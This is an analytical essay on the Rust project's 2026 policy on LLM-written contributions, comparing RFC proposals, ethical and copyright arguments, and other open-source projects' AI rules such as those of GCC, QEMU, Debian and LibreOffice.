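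In the RFC (Rust Project, 2026), checking with care means giving the work the attention you would give a parachute you were about to wear. Authors may be wrong about their code, but they must be able to picture how it works and explain why they are confident in it. Even excellent code is banned if its author accepted it without reading it. The middle position therefore shares Naur's concern with what the programmer knows, and ignores only which tool produced the code.

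clarfonthey thought that this let people off too easily: "so, as long as I'm clueless, it's okay?" In clarfonthey's alternative, the necessary understanding depends on the task. Someone chasing a Windows bug that appears only on certain processors may try things until one works, but someone who claims to have made code faster should know why, or have measurements. This is easier to apply because a reviewer can ask for the measurements, whereas nobody can check what an author sincerely believed.

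Some people on the side friendlier to AI supported RFC 3950. Turbo87 considered it a minimum that both sides might accept. Pete LeVasseur preferred it to jyn514's narrower policy because it banned the contributions that had caused trouble without banning what members such as nikomatsakis were already doing successfully.

alice-i-cecile, an experienced reviewer, doubted that it would help. Good LLM-generated work from trusted authors still needs careful review, and if the rule amounted to an endorsement, more of it would arrive and the shortage of reviewers would get worse. The RFC stated that it did not endorse AI tools. But a contributor deciding whether to use one mostly wants to know whether the project will accept the result. This objection holds even if every author understands every line. It also applies to anything else that makes good authors faster, so it supports a limit on how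 much work reviewers have to take on more than a judgement about LLMs. The adopted policy sets such a limit by requiring authors to find a willing reviewer first.

RFC 3950 did not require disclosure, which is consistent with the view that understanding is all that matters. traviscross cited *The Transparency Dilemma*, which found that people had less trust in those who disclosed AI use, even when the work was equally good. alice-i-cecile replied that this confused trust in a contribution with trust in a person, and that while it may be reasonable to trust generated code less, regularly hiding its origin damages trust in the author. Nethercote added that people who dislike disclosed LLM work react even worse when they discover that someone hid their LLM use.

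On 24 May, traviscross closed both RFCs, saying they would not have voted for the proposal. They now thought the Code of Conduct should remain Rust's only moderation policy and doubted that moderators could enforce the new rules fairly. In their view, some guesswork was tolerable when a reviewer was only closing a PR, but not when the project might ban someone who had contributed for years. steffahn then clarified that the author had withdrawn the proposals and that the project's leadership had not rejected them.

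This is a good reason not to ban people for failing to understand their code, but it doesn't show that understanding is the wrong standard. A reviewer can apply that standard by asking a question and closing the PR if the answer makes no sense.

### Should established members have more freedom?

In February, oli-obk suggested that members could use AI for their work on Rust because the project already trusted them, while new contributors' work should be "obviously free of AI". The restriction on newcomers would save reviewers work, help newcomers learn, and let the project find out whom to trust. The last reason is a direct problem for judging code on its merits. Good PRs normally earn a newcomer trust, but oli-obk warned that AI can "emulate competence for quite a while".

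Some Python projects have considered the same distinction. *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI* discusses tighter rules for first-time contributors to SciPy, a scientific library. It quotes the rule of mypy, a type checker whose maintainers discourage newcomers from using LLMs and close their PRs if an LLM generated most of the work with little human input. They want long-term contributors who understand mypy's code. One participant in the SciPy discussion agreed because, in their experience, most newcomers who had AI write their contributions never came back.

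jyn514 rejected separate standards for Rust partly because they would reinforce existing power structures. Existing members largely decide who joins them. If only members could use a tool that saved them time, newcomers would have to prove themselves without it. Members also have better access to such tools already. traviscross noted that they all get GitHub Copilot Pro free and wanted the project to obtain much higher limits for them, while RalfJung worried that the price of agents would make it harder for others to start contributing at all.

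On the other hand, a newcomer's restrictions can be temporary, and reviewers have always relied more on contributors they know. Identical rules also ignore useful evidence, such as a contributor's decade of good work. The adopted policy itself treats people differently, because it exempts members from the ban on soundness-critical code.

marcoieni, of the infrastructure team, suggested another way to take experience into account, which was to let reviewers filter PRs by project membership or by how many times the author had contributed before. Each reviewer could then decide how much weight to give an author's record. A long-standing contributor from outside the project's teams would benefit too. A simple count would be easy to inflate with generated PRs, so reviewers would also need to look at how well the author had explained the earlier ones.

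## Should the project take a moral or legal position on AI?

Some contributors object to how AI companies build and run LLMs, so they would oppose an LLM-written patch even if it were flawless and came from a trusted expert. The adopted policy takes no position on that objection, and Nelson also kept copyright out of the discussion.

### The moral objections

In the comments that nikomatsakis collected in February, Cyborus04 wrote that companies train LLMs on stolen data, and doubted that anyone could train a comparable model on licensed data alone. clarfonthey argues at greater length in the Rust Project's RFC 3959 (2026) that people who publish text or code do not permit every use of it, and that training can be wrong even if it is legal. clarfonthey's example is chardet, a Python library whose licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes. Its code has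 since been rewritten with Claude Code. If the result counts as a new work, the rewrite has removed a condition its original authors set, which clarfonthey calls "license laundering".

Other members objected to AI's energy use. tomassedovic, one of Rust's programme managers, complained that coal plants due to close are staying open and that large technology companies are retreating from their climate commitments. clarfonthey, whose main example was xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, said that 35 gas turbines there were installed without a permit and pollute the air of a historically Black community.

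RalfJung worried that the few companies that can afford to create the best models control who may use them and for what, which is the opposite of free software's purpose. Guillaume Gomez added that these companies keep raising their prices.

Using a different model could address some of these objections. RalfJung had heard that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were getting fairly close to the proprietary ones, and thought hosting one would reduce the dependence on a few companies. Cleaner electricity would resolve much of the complaint about energy. Neither change would satisfy Cyborus04, because a company can train an open-weight model on the same data without asking anyone's permission.

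The effect of a Rust policy is harder to estimate. clarfonthey argues that using LLMs does harm mainly by funding the industry, and puts the Rust Foundation's 2025 income at $5.1 million. If employers give each developer an AI budget of $30,000, clarfonthey's deliberately low figure for a salary, the budgets of 170 developers would equal that income. The comparison shows how much money is involved, but not how much of it depends on Rust. An employer who buys AI for a developer's whole job will probably keep buying it even if one open-source project refuses the output. clarfonthey's better argument is that Rust has become influential enough for other projects to follow its example.

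ahicks92, the blind former contributor who opposed the RFC, thought many of the harms were overblown. In the discussion of clarfonthey's proposal, ahicks92 argued that most things do some harm and some good, that a shower uses more resources than a day of Claude, and that Rust does not ban contributors from driving cars. clarfonthey answered that no other tool had made it so hard to find a job or buy a computer. ahicks92 gave no figures for the shower, but the comparison does show that "AI does harm" is not enough to justify a ban. It is weaker against the objection about consent, since a shower takes nothing from anyone without permission.

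### Is tolerating AI the same as endorsing it?

Cyborus04 thinks a project cannot avoid the moral question. If AI harms people, treating its use as a private choice implies that the harm is acceptable, so a project that supports developers who use AI endorses it.

davidtwco starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree. Rust needs contributors from many countries, cultures and backgrounds, and an official moral stance has an "invisible cost" in people who decide that Rust isn't for them. The project should therefore leave the choice to individuals, including maintainers who want nothing to do with AI.

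nikomatsakis argues from what AI makes possible. It helps people take on problems they would otherwise have avoided, and nikomatsakis wants Rust to help people succeed at building foundational software. The project should therefore make its tools work well with agents, while trying to reduce AI's energy use, unequal access and dependence on closed software. nikomatsakis called this a wish and did not propose it, knowing that other members had concerns.

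davidtwco could accept everything Cyborus04 believes about AI's harms without changing position, and nikomatsakis mentions several of the same problems. Cyborus04 and nikomatsakis agree that the project should take a position, but they want opposite ones. Cyborus04 and davidtwco mainly disagree about whether a project shares responsibility for choices it leaves to its members.

Cyborus04's answer goes too far, because permitting AI use does not always amount to endorsing it. Even RFC 3959, the strictest of the proposals, lets contributors use LLMs for trivial work, and clarfonthey writes that this is not an endorsement. Spending the project's time on helping people use AI is different from permitting it. oli-obk did not want AI documentation to "gobble up resources", and a member could agree while tolerating what others do privately.

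davidtwco's argument has a gap as well, because declining to take a stance also puts people off. In the RFC's discussion thread, several people, some of whom had made small contributions to Rust, wrote that they would not contribute without a policy like clarfonthey's. One of them, olivia-fl, cared less about the rules than about the project taking the ethical issues seriously. ahicks92, on the other side, would probably use Rust less in new projects if it banned LLMs. The thread attracted people who already felt strongly, so it doesn't show which group is larger. But Rust will lose some contributors whatever it decides.

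The project's funding also makes neutrality harder to believe in. On 17 June 2026, the Rust Foundation (2026) announced that OpenAI had joined as a Platinum Member and would contribute $600,000 in total, about 12% of the income clarfonthey gives for 2025. The Rust Foundation's *On OpenAI's Support for Rust* emphasises that the Rust project still makes its own decisions. davidtwco had favoured taking AI companies' money to support maintainers, despite the objections to those companies. clarfonthey had already said that the sponsors' interests were no reason to relax the rules. Nothing suggests that the project relaxed them because of the donation, since seven weeks after the announcement Nelson announced a policy that bans most LLM-created code by default.

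### What RFC 3959 proposed

clarfonthey opened RFC 3959 on 4 May as a policy for the whole project, intended to reduce the harm LLMs do by limiting their use and their control over Rust. In the June version, clarfonthey summarises it in seven points:

1. Trivial LLM use is always allowed.
2. Moderators treat slop as spam.
3. Contributors must disclose any use that might not be trivial.
4. If a contributor discloses non-trivial use, the project rejects the contribution but takes no further action.
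5. Reviewers may reject code that its author does not fully understand.
6. Repeatedly lying about LLM use violates the Code of Conduct.
7. People who make an earnest effort to use LLMs less deserve praise, even if they do not stop.

The last point has no equivalent in the adopted policy, which tries to protect Rust but does not try to change how much AI its contributors use elsewhere.

LLM use is trivial if the LLM makes no creative decision. clarfonthey's examples include transcribing speech, completing syntax, checking spelling and writing boilerplate. clarfonthey also says that anyone who worries about whether their work is slop has probably put in enough effort that it isn't.

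Most disputed work would fall between these extremes. One example is Ana, the invented newcomer whose agent fixed the line-length check in tidy. If she decides to count characters and her editor completes the line, the use is trivial. If the agent chooses that solution and writes the change, reviewers would have to reject it under the RFC, however carefully she checked it, but a willing reviewer could accept it under the adopted policy.

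| Matter | RFC 3959 | Adopted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole Rust project, including chat and blog posts | Five teams' work in rust-lang/rust |
| Non-trivial LLM-created code | Rejected | Eligible under the experiment |
| Trivial use | No disclosure | Disclosure required |
| LLM text in replies on GitHub | Allowed if the poster has reviewed it and adds something | Banned unless marked as a quotation, in a comment that makes sense without it |
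| Review bots | Unsupervised bots banned | Allowed once a maintainer approves the bot |
| Instruction files for agents | Kept out of repositories | Allowed, but may only summarise documentation written for people |
| View of AI's ethics | Condemns the industry and most use | None |

The RFC is therefore looser in two respects. olivia-fl pointed out that if contributors must disclose even trivial use, people who rely on an LLM because of a disability have to mark themselves as disabled. They could disclose the LLM without giving the reason, but colleagues might ask or guess. The RFC's rule on trivial use avoids this problem, which is a more serious objection to the adopted policy's disclosure rule than the inconvenience of disclosing.

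The RFC gives accessibility less weight when LLM use is more than trivial. clarfonthey accepted that barring LLMs from writing the important parts of a program would make contributing harder for some blind people, and that some would be unable or unwilling to take part. clarfonthey proposed building better tools without LLMs, but this would not help anyone who wants to contribute now. olivia-fl would reject even an LLM-generated PR that made the compiler's errors easier to use with a screen reader.

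The first version required people to disclose non-trivial LLM use but did not ban it. clarfonthey added the ban on 14 May, after news that the Colossus data centre now powered Claude Code. The news was an odd reason to ban every LLM, since it concerned one data centre and one company's product. clarfonthey doubted that many people would switch to another model, and thought the other arguments justified a ban anyway.

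The ban also undermined the RFC's effort to encourage honesty. Many LLM users had indicated that they might hide their use for fear of the consequences, and clarfonthey wanted them to be able to speak openly. After the change, they could get such a PR merged only by successfully lying about how they made it.

Parts of the RFC concern the ability of LLMs instead of ethics. clarfonthey writes that LLMs cannot reason and that tools such as Claude Code rely on brute force, repeatedly trying something and reacting to the result. The commenter comex replied that people work this way too. Claude has since found a long-standing soundness bug in rustc, so the claim that LLMs cannot reason is a poor basis for policy. The moral case is stronger without that claim, because taking people's work without consent is no more acceptable if the resulting model is good.

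traviscross nominated the RFC for discussion by the leadership council on 8 May, and oli-obk took it off the list on 11 June. oli-obk explained that the council had nothing concrete to discuss, but that someone could nominate the RFC again once the rust-lang/rust policy was settled. It was still open the next day, without a decision.

### The four barred topics

Nelson's pull request for rust-lang/rust, rust-forge#1040, originally began with a list of things that no comment could mention:

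- the long-term social or economic impact of LLMs
- their environmental impact
- the copyright status of their output
- moral judgements about people who use them

jyn514 explained that members still considered these topics important, but had already discussed them at great length on Zulip without agreeing. The repository needed a policy whatever the answers were, so the pull request was the wrong place to continue. Nelson asked the moderators to enforce the rule.

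On 15 May, DeVault, a free-software developer, reproduced the four topics and the sentence about the moderators in a blog post without comment. The selection suggests disapproval. The post leaves out Nelson's explanation, so a reader could easily conclude that Rust had banned all discussion of AI's harms, when the rule applied to only one pull request.

By 19 May, Nelson had softened the wording to call the topics "off topic for this PR specifically", and the description linked to a separate thread on ethical issues. The moderators did not reopen the question. When the moderator apiraino announced on 17 May that the thread was locked again, they told critics that the team understood their concerns but that leaving these topics out was "not negotiable". The commenter astrojuanlu understood the urgency but complained that the project was allowing only "crumbs of debate".

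The restriction was a reasonable way to finish the document, because members who had already failed to agree on AI's effect on the climate were unlikely to agree while reviewing one file. But outsiders had less reason to accept that everyone had already discussed the matter, because only members could read the Zulip channel. nikomatsakis's public summary covered the main arguments but not the discussion that followed.

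The list also left unclear whether people could object to training LLMs on others' work without permission. That objection is not about the copyright in an LLM's output or the character of its users, so someone could reasonably have thought it was still on topic until apiraino's message ruled out ethics in general.

### Can a rule on conduct be neutral?

The Rust Project's policy acknowledges that many members find AI valuable and that many others think its effects on society and the climate make any use unacceptable. It justifies its rules by values that both groups share, such as building a community of experts, rather than siding with either group. Cyborus04 could follow every rule and still believe that LLM users are doing wrong.

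The policy's reasons are therefore close to neutral, but its effects cannot be. A person who thinks all LLM use is wrong has to share a project with people who do it. A newcomer who thinks agents write the best code still cannot submit an agent's change to the trait system. A stricter or looser rule would also leave some people unhappy, though not the same people.

Barring the moral arguments also affected which rules could be adopted. Supporters of a total ban could argue in the pull request that it would save reviewers' time, but those whose only reasons were moral could not make their case there. People who wanted looser rules could still argue that LLMs were useful. Diggsey, another commenter, predicted that a policy satisfying the practical concerns would probably not satisfy the ethical ones.

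clarfonthey argues that the project already takes ethical positions. Its Code of Conduct promises a welcoming environment regardless of experience, gender identity, disability and much else, which is more than most of the technology industry offers. In clarfonthey's view, Rust therefore cannot treat ethics as somebody else's business. This is right, but the Code of Conduct governs how people in the project treat each other. The moral objections to AI are mostly about how a supplier treats outsiders, such as the authors of its training data or the people who live near its turbines. A rule based on that would be a much larger step, and members would have to explain why it applied to AI companies but not to the makers of their computers.

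Members could still decide to take that step, but they did not agree to, and under Rust's governance that is enough reason for leaving a position out of the policy. Leaving it out still has consequences, so Nelson's policy is easier to defend as a compromise that the ratifying teams could accept than as a neutral policy.

### Copyright

Merging LLM-written code into Rust carries two legal risks. If nobody owns the copyright in the code, the project may be unable to enforce its licence on it. If the code closely matches protected code from the training data, somebody else may own it, and the project may have no right to distribute it.

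Rust's project directors asked the Rust Foundation's lawyers about AI-generated contributions. According to nikomatsakis's summary, the lawyers had no significant concerns under US law. Some courts have found that AI-generated code has no copyright, and the lawyers expected others to agree. Rust can still distribute such code, because nobody owns it. Any original expression that a person adds belongs to that person, who can license it as usual. Lawsuits had not revealed a significant problem with copying, and matching passages are often too short or unoriginal for copyright to protect.

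Ubiratan Soares feared that the more AI contributions a project accepts, the less able it will be to enforce terms such as attribution. This matters less for Rust than for many projects. Its MIT and Apache licences already let people do almost anything with the code, as clarfonthey acknowledges despite opposing LLMs. The risk is greater for GCC, which rejects legally significant LLM output, because its licence relies on copyright to make distributors share their changes.

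apiraino compared the unsolved copyright questions to a sword of Damocles. That comparison fits the risk of copying better, because the lawyers' reassurance depends partly on what lawsuits have shown so far. A later case could reveal a protected passage in code that Rust released years earlier, and by then it could be hard to remove. The risk looks small for any single contribution, but it grows with the amount of such code.

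The US ruling that clarfonthey cites is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, from March 2025. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture made by a system called the Creativity Machine, naming the machine as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused because an author must be human, and a federal appeals court agreed. The ruling supports the lawyers' view of code that an LLM generates by itself. It is less helpful for code that a contributor has directed and edited, because Thaler's application named no human author.

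Nelson described the advice from US lawyers as initial and wrote that the project still needed to consult lawyers in the EU and elsewhere. jyn514's pull request still included that sentence on 1 June, and Nelson's August announcement does not mention an answer.

For Europe, clarfonthey cites a 2023 decision by the Municipal Court in Prague, which a 2025 study for the European Parliament calls a reference point in the debate. The court decided that a user who had written a detailed description for an AI system was not the author of the resulting image, because the user had not chosen its composition, colours or shading. The result resembles the American one, but it comes from one Czech court and concerns an image. The decision also does not address whether an LLM's output infringes someone else's copyright, which is the more serious risk for a project with Rust's licences. The project could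 help contributors by publishing the American advice in full and stating whether it has received any from Europe.

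## How do other open-source projects' rules compare?

Other projects' rules range from bans on any use of generative AI to no special requirements. Rust's policy is towards the strict end. jyn514's pull request, drawing on research by Jane Lusby, lists other projects' policies from the least to the most friendly to AI.

### Bans

postmarketOS, an operating system for phones, has one of the strictest policies. Its *AI Policy* forbids contributors to submit anything created even partly by generative AI, or to recommend AI tools to each other for solving problems with postmarketOS.

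Open Source Says No, a catalogue of AI policies, listed 22 projects with bans in November 2026. According to the catalogue, Zig, a programming language that competes with Rust, has a rule of "No LLMs for patches / pull requests" and also bans them for issues. Servo, a browser engine, rejects content generated by LLMs "or other probabilistic tools". Both entries were last checked on 12 October. Some other bans are unusual in scope. The search engine Meilisearch bars generated content only from outside contributors, and stb, a collection of C libraries, refuses even handwritten code if an AI has reviewed it.

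QEMU, which lets one kind of computer run software built for another, bans AI-generated content for legal reasons. Its contributors must sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit their code. QEMU's *Code provenance* explains that the copyright and licence of LLM output are too unclear for anyone to sign with confidence. Maintainers therefore decline a patch if they know or suspect that it contains such output. Contributors may still use an LLM for research or debugging.

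QEMU has considered relaxing this ban. On 29 May, Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, proposed allowing LLM-created tests, documentation, mechanical changes, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. For anything else, contributors would have to ask a maintainer first. Bonzini argued that the tools had improved and that projects accepting AI-assisted work had not run into serious legal trouble. But the ban was still in place when Open Source Says No checked it on 12 October.

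### Partial restrictions

GCC's steering committee announced its policy on 29 July 2026, a week before Rust's announcement, according to *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями*. A working group approved in April prepared it. Under its *AI Policy*, GCC declines "legally significant" LLM contributions, except for test cases. It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* puts the threshold at around 15 lines of code or text and adds that one person's smaller edits can together exceed it.

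Any LLM-generated content that GCC accepts needs an "Assisted-by" tag in the commit message. A person who understands the change must submit it, and a person must decide whether to merge it. GCC's policy, like Rust's, doesn't cover code imported from other projects. GCC will review the policy by the start of 2027.

LibreOffice, an office suite, has the rules most like Rust's. Saunders announced them on 24 November in *Updated (and more restrictive) policy for LLM usage in LibreOffice development* (2026). Contributors must disclose LLM use and be able to explain every changed line in their own words. They may not have an LLM write commit messages, comments, bug reports or messages to other people, and some parts of the code are off limits to LLMs. LibreOffice is stricter than Rust in requiring contributors to get permission before they use an LLM in their work. Rust contributors can write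 the code first and then look for a willing reviewer.

### Personal responsibility

jyn514 places the Linux kernel among the projects that allow LLM use under supervision and hold a person ultimately responsible. The Linux distribution Fedora has a rule of this kind. Brooks (2025), in *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*, sets out that contributors may use AI but must vouch for the quality, licence compliance and usefulness of what they submit. They must also disclose AI use when it accounts for a significant part of the contribution.

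These projects differ in how well they expect authors to understand their code. Mesa, a graphics library, asks authors to understand their code at least well enough to explain why the change is beneficial. jyn514 reads this as leaving room for newcomers who only partly understand their code. Rust's experiment requires full understanding.

### Debian's vote

In August 2026, Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, asked its 1,045 developers to vote on the use of generative AI. Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) records 425 votes. Developers ranked eight proposals and "None of the above", and "Responsible Use of Generative AI" beat every other option in head-to-head comparisons.

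The winning text of Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits AI. Contributors must understand, review and test generated material, which must meet the same standards as any other work. Debian encourages disclosure but does not require it. Contributors should not give confidential project information to outside AI services without authorisation, and should discuss bulk changes before making them.

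A proposal to add a ban to Debian's Social Contract, the project's founding statement of principles, needed a three-to-one majority over "None of the above" but lost to it by 144 votes to 257.

Another proposal, "Debian is created by humans", was based partly on Rust's and GCC's policies. It would have kept LLM output out of code, documentation, bug reports and messages, while letting contributors use LLMs for research and criticism. It beat "None of the above" by only 213 to 192 and lost to the winning text by 251 to 139. The vote is weak evidence of how Debian's developers would have voted on Rust's actual policy, because the proposal had no experiment and no exception for trivial changes. But it shows that most of those who expressed a preference did not want to exclude LLM output in general.

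The closest competitor, which lost to the winner by 203 to 148, also allowed AI-assisted work. Under it, contributors should disclose substantial AI use and check that they have the right to submit any third-party material in the output.

How each project makes decisions probably also affected the result. Debian could adopt a short, permissive statement even though a large minority, 126 voters, preferred "None of the above" to it. But Rust needed a text that almost all its designated reviewers could tolerate.

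By contrast, members of Codeberg had voted a month earlier, by 358 to 144, to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, meaning software written largely by prompting an LLM, according to *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026). Codeberg is a non-profit site that hosts open-source projects, including Zig.

### KDE, GNOME and GHC

KDE, which develops one of the two best-known desktop environments for Linux, has a guideline on AI use. Lahtinen (2026) posted it as a draft in March in *Super Simple AI Policy proposal*. An earlier proposal in the same discussion held contributors to the same expectations whatever tools they used. One participant in the forum thread *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy* considered the guideline sufficient. They argued that a ban would encourage skilled LLM users to lie, and that reviewers already rejected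 most poor work.

*KDE and AI, and you, and me* (Nate, 2026) describes an attempt to tighten KDE's rules after a developer complained about a flood of slop. Nate's first draft made clear that maintainers could ignore or close such submissions, and it was mostly well received at first. In September, after a conference talk had proposed an "AI-native KDE", Nate posted a second draft. Two strangers began arguing in the comments about the morality of AI, and one published the other's personal information. KDE locked the comments and eventually banned both. An outsider then started a campaign for a total ban on AI, and the draft was taken down.

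Nate says that people who disapproved of LLMs derailed an attempt to restrict them. This makes Nelson's decision to keep moral arguments out of the Rust pull request look more sensible, although moderators still had to lock that pull request.

GNOME seems to have had no project-wide policy in September 2026, when one of its developers proposed one. The proposal, *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want* (Petridis, 2026), would ban LLMs from creating or modifying anything submitted to GNOME, and contributors might have to prove that they had complied. Individual GNOME projects can set their own rules, and Debian cites an announcement that Loupe, GNOME's image viewer, no longer accepts generative AI contributions.

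The developers of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, were still discussing a draft in late July. It made anyone who posted an LLM-generated review responsible for every line. Simon Jakobi wanted to drop this requirement for clearly marked reviews, so that LLMs could catch some problems before a person spent time on the code. Tom (2026) was "initially horrified" but came to think the idea could work if a reviewer ran the tool by choice and checked any bug it reported. Rust's policy similarly makes a reviewer who adopts a bot's comment responsible for the analysis.

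The table covers the projects whose rules are settled enough to compare. A dash means the rule as quoted does not address the point.

| Project | AI-written code | AI-written prose | Disclosure | Stated reason | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | Banned by default; non-critical code eligible with a willing reviewer | Banned, with exceptions for trivial changes, translations and marked quotations | Required | Shared understanding and reviewers' time | Reviewers close PRs; moderators can warn or ban people who lie |
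| Zig | Banned | Banned in issues | – | The origins of original thought | Part of the code of conduct |
| Servo | Banned | Banned in documentation and issues | – | Several practical concerns | – |
| QEMU | Banned | Banned in patches | – | Unclear copyright and licensing | Maintainers decline patches on knowledge or suspicion |
| GCC | Banned if legally significant, except in tests | Same threshold for contributed text | Required | None in the policy itself | Maintainers decline the change and guide the contributor |
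| LibreOffice | Allowed with permission, outside certain areas | Banned in commit messages, comments, bug reports and messages | Required | A focus on human-generated code | Author must be able to explain every line |
| Debian | Allowed | Allowed | Encouraged | Productivity and personal responsibility | Existing standards only |

### How the reason shapes the rule

Suppose a contributor has an LLM write a 10-line bug fix, a 40-line test and a paragraph explaining them. GCC could accept the test, and also the fix if it falls below the legal threshold. Rust could accept both under the experiment, but the contributor would have to write the explanation themselves. Debian could accept all three without disclosure, and QEMU would decline the patch.

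GCC's treatment of the test makes sense if the main worry is copyright. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) explains that a bad test is much easier to remove than bad code. Nothing else in the compiler depends on a test, so developers can delete it without rewriting other parts. The contributor's understanding of the test does not affect its copyright, although GCC requires that understanding separately.

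Rust's reviewers use an explanation to judge what its author understands, and copyright plays no part in the rule. A generated explanation is easy to delete, but it may already have misled the reviewer by then. Rust therefore bans generated explanations, which GCC has the least legal reason to worry about, and does not exempt tests.

These two concerns conflicted in the QEMU discussion. Bonzini would allow generated documentation because it is easy to remove if a copyright problem emerges. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected that code at least has to compile and pass tests, while only people can check documentation. He added that documentation should record what the developers intended, which is lost if an LLM derives the documentation from the code. Michael Tsirkin answered that AI was very helpful to people writing in a second language.

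Maydell also asked who should be able to make exceptions. A maintainer who is willing to review AI-written code can reasonably accept it if the problem is the reviewing work. But if the problem is that the project might later have to remove copied code, that maintainer's willingness does not protect everybody else. Tsirkin suggested that a maintainer might recognise code so specific to QEMU that copying was very unlikely.

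Rust's experiment largely follows Maydell's distinction. A willing reviewer can take on the extra work of Ana's fix to tidy, but cannot approve Ben's change to the trait system, because Rust's users would bear the risk of unsound code. The exemption for project members departs from this distinction by letting an author and a reviewer accept that risk on users' behalf.

Ethical objections tend to produce broader rules because they concern the use of the tool as well as its output. Someone who objects to how companies train LLMs has little reason to make an exception for tests, and postmarketOS's ban on recommending AI tools applies even if the advice never leads to a contribution. Petridis objects on community grounds instead, arguing that GNOME exists for the people who make it and that reviewing chatbot output for free will not attract new contributors.

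However, a strong moral objection does not always lead to a strict rule. One proposal in Debian's vote called the climate damage from LLMs a "deal-breaker" but only encouraged contributors to avoid using LLMs. Its supporters thought LLM use was hard or impossible to detect, and they wanted to condemn it without condemning the people who do it.

### What is unusual about Rust's policy?

Other projects have adopted or proposed similar requirements to ask before submitting LLM-created code. LibreOffice requires permission, Miri requires a mentor, and Bonzini's proposal would treat larger AI-generated changes as experiments that a maintainer could refuse.

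Under Rust's circuit breaker, the project stops merging LLM-created PRs once they exceed half of all merges in six weeks. No other policy in the table has a comparable limit. GCC's threshold of about 15 lines and QEMU's proposed threshold of 20 restrict the size of individual changes, which reduces the amount of possibly copied code in each one but does not stop LLM-created changes from becoming the majority.

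Under Rust's policy, teams also may not make using an LLM necessary for taking part, and nobody may harass a contributor for using one. GCC similarly asks everyone to presume good faith and to guide people who have not yet followed the rules.

### What happened after other projects set rules?

The evidence is mostly individual accounts, none of which compares contributions before and after a rule took effect. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* summarises one from a maintainer of manual pages who has enforced a ban. Contributors admitted using AI when the maintainer confronted them, and some then rewrote their patches by hand while others left. This suggests that a ban can work on people who are caught, but the maintainer would not know about anyone who wasn't.

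A developer of systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, reported the opposite experience. systemd dropped its requirement to label AI-assisted code because code that competent programmers wrote with recent models had become indistinguishable from handwritten code. In *AI-generated contributions to Qt*, a participant explains that KDE objects to tags naming an AI tool because it sees them as closer to advertising.

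Bans also do little about problems outside the code. QEMU's developers still faced what Bonzini called an "incredible uptick" in security reports, which a rule on patches does not reduce. Saunders notes that LibreOffice cannot sensibly refuse security reports made with LLMs. Yang and colleagues found that a ban may not even stop coding agents.

According to Bonzini, permissive rules have not yet caused the legal disputes that some projects feared, though copied code could go unnoticed for years. Their effect on reviewers is less clear. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* that Debian added no new check, so its reviewers still have only the code to judge by.

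Some projects are still loosening their rules, while others are tightening them. systemd has dropped its labels, but LibreOffice has tightened its policy, and *Add QEP428* (nyalldawson, 2026) proposed replacing the AI policy of QGIS, a mapping program, with a complete ban. Saunders links to the note-taking app Joplin and the proof checker Lean as examples of projects that went further and stopped accepting public contributions while they worked out what to do about LLMs. That relieves reviewers, but it also turns away newcomers who don't use an LLM.

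## How will the project judge the experiment and change the rules?

Rust's teams also expect to change their rules. Under the Rust Project's policy, the experiment with LLM-created code is meant to inform a later, non-experimental policy. But it has no end date, and the current policy does not define success or failure.

### What the project wants to know

The policy lists three questions: whether people are doing interesting and useful things with LLMs, whether they are learning, and whether they contribute again. Nelson repeats them in the announcement and expects the answers to influence later changes.

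None of the questions is about reviewers' time, although the shortage of reviewers was one of the main reasons for the policy. LLM users could submit useful code, learn from it and come back, and still take up more of reviewers' time than they save. The size of the backlog won't show whether this is happening. A snapshot of the Rust Project's merge queue from autumn 2026 lists 1,485 PRs in total, while Nelson counted 1,281 open PRs in August. If both figures count open PRs, the backlog has grown by about 200, but neither shows how many PRs involve an LLM.

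Information for judging the experiment comes from the `ai-assisted` label and the private Zulip channel where labelled PRs appear. The channel bans discussion of an author's effort, communication style or intent, which protects authors from gossip they can't see. The ban also makes it hard to find out there whether people are learning, because mentioning that an author's explanations had improved over three PRs would be off topic. Somebody has to collect that evidence from the PRs themselves.

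Anyone can count the labels on GitHub, but the project itself has reported little. On 31 August, the Rust Project (2026) listed the policy among recent news but gave no figures for the experiment.

Repeat contributions are the easiest of the three to measure. The project could list everyone who opened a labelled PR and check who opens another within six months, though for PRs opened in August that period runs until February 2027. Usefulness is harder to measure, because a merged PR may later need a repair or turn out to be a bad idea. Learning is the hardest, because if Ana's second fix to tidy needs fewer corrections than her first, she may have learnt something or she may have switched to a better model.

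### What the labels miss

Because reviewers don't have to look for undisclosed LLM use, a generated PR that looks handwritten will normally go through without a label. Private use isn't counted either, so someone who spends a month asking an LLM questions about the trait system and then writes a fix from scratch counts as a contributor who did not use AI, even though this may be the best example of learning with an LLM.

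The label may also cover too much. The policy requires "ai-assisted" for LLM-created PRs, but the name sounds broader. A reviewer could easily add it to a PR whose author wrote the commits by hand and only had an LLM review them, like the one in the Rust Project's *Writing code with LLMs*. It is also unclear whether one trivial editor completion makes a whole PR LLM-created.

Even if every PR were labelled correctly, newcomers who take part in the experiment could differ from those who don't. Suppose 40 newcomers submit labelled PRs and 16 of them (40%) return within six months, while only 20% of other newcomers return. This would not show that LLMs doubled the rate. All 40 had found a reviewer in advance, and many would have introduced themselves on Zulip and described their experience. People who do that are probably already keener, and having a reviewer who has agreed to help them is a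 good reason to come back.

The comparison would be fairer if the project offered the same arrangement to newcomers who write their code by hand. The project could also record everyone who asks for a reviewer in `#llm-mentoring`, including those who never get one. Tracking by label leaves those people out because they have no PR to label.

### The planned survey

A participant in *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* promised to survey maintainers and recent contributors for more detailed views than a yes or no to "the entire concept of LLMs", but gave no date. Before that, nikomatsakis had planned a survey of members but not finished it.

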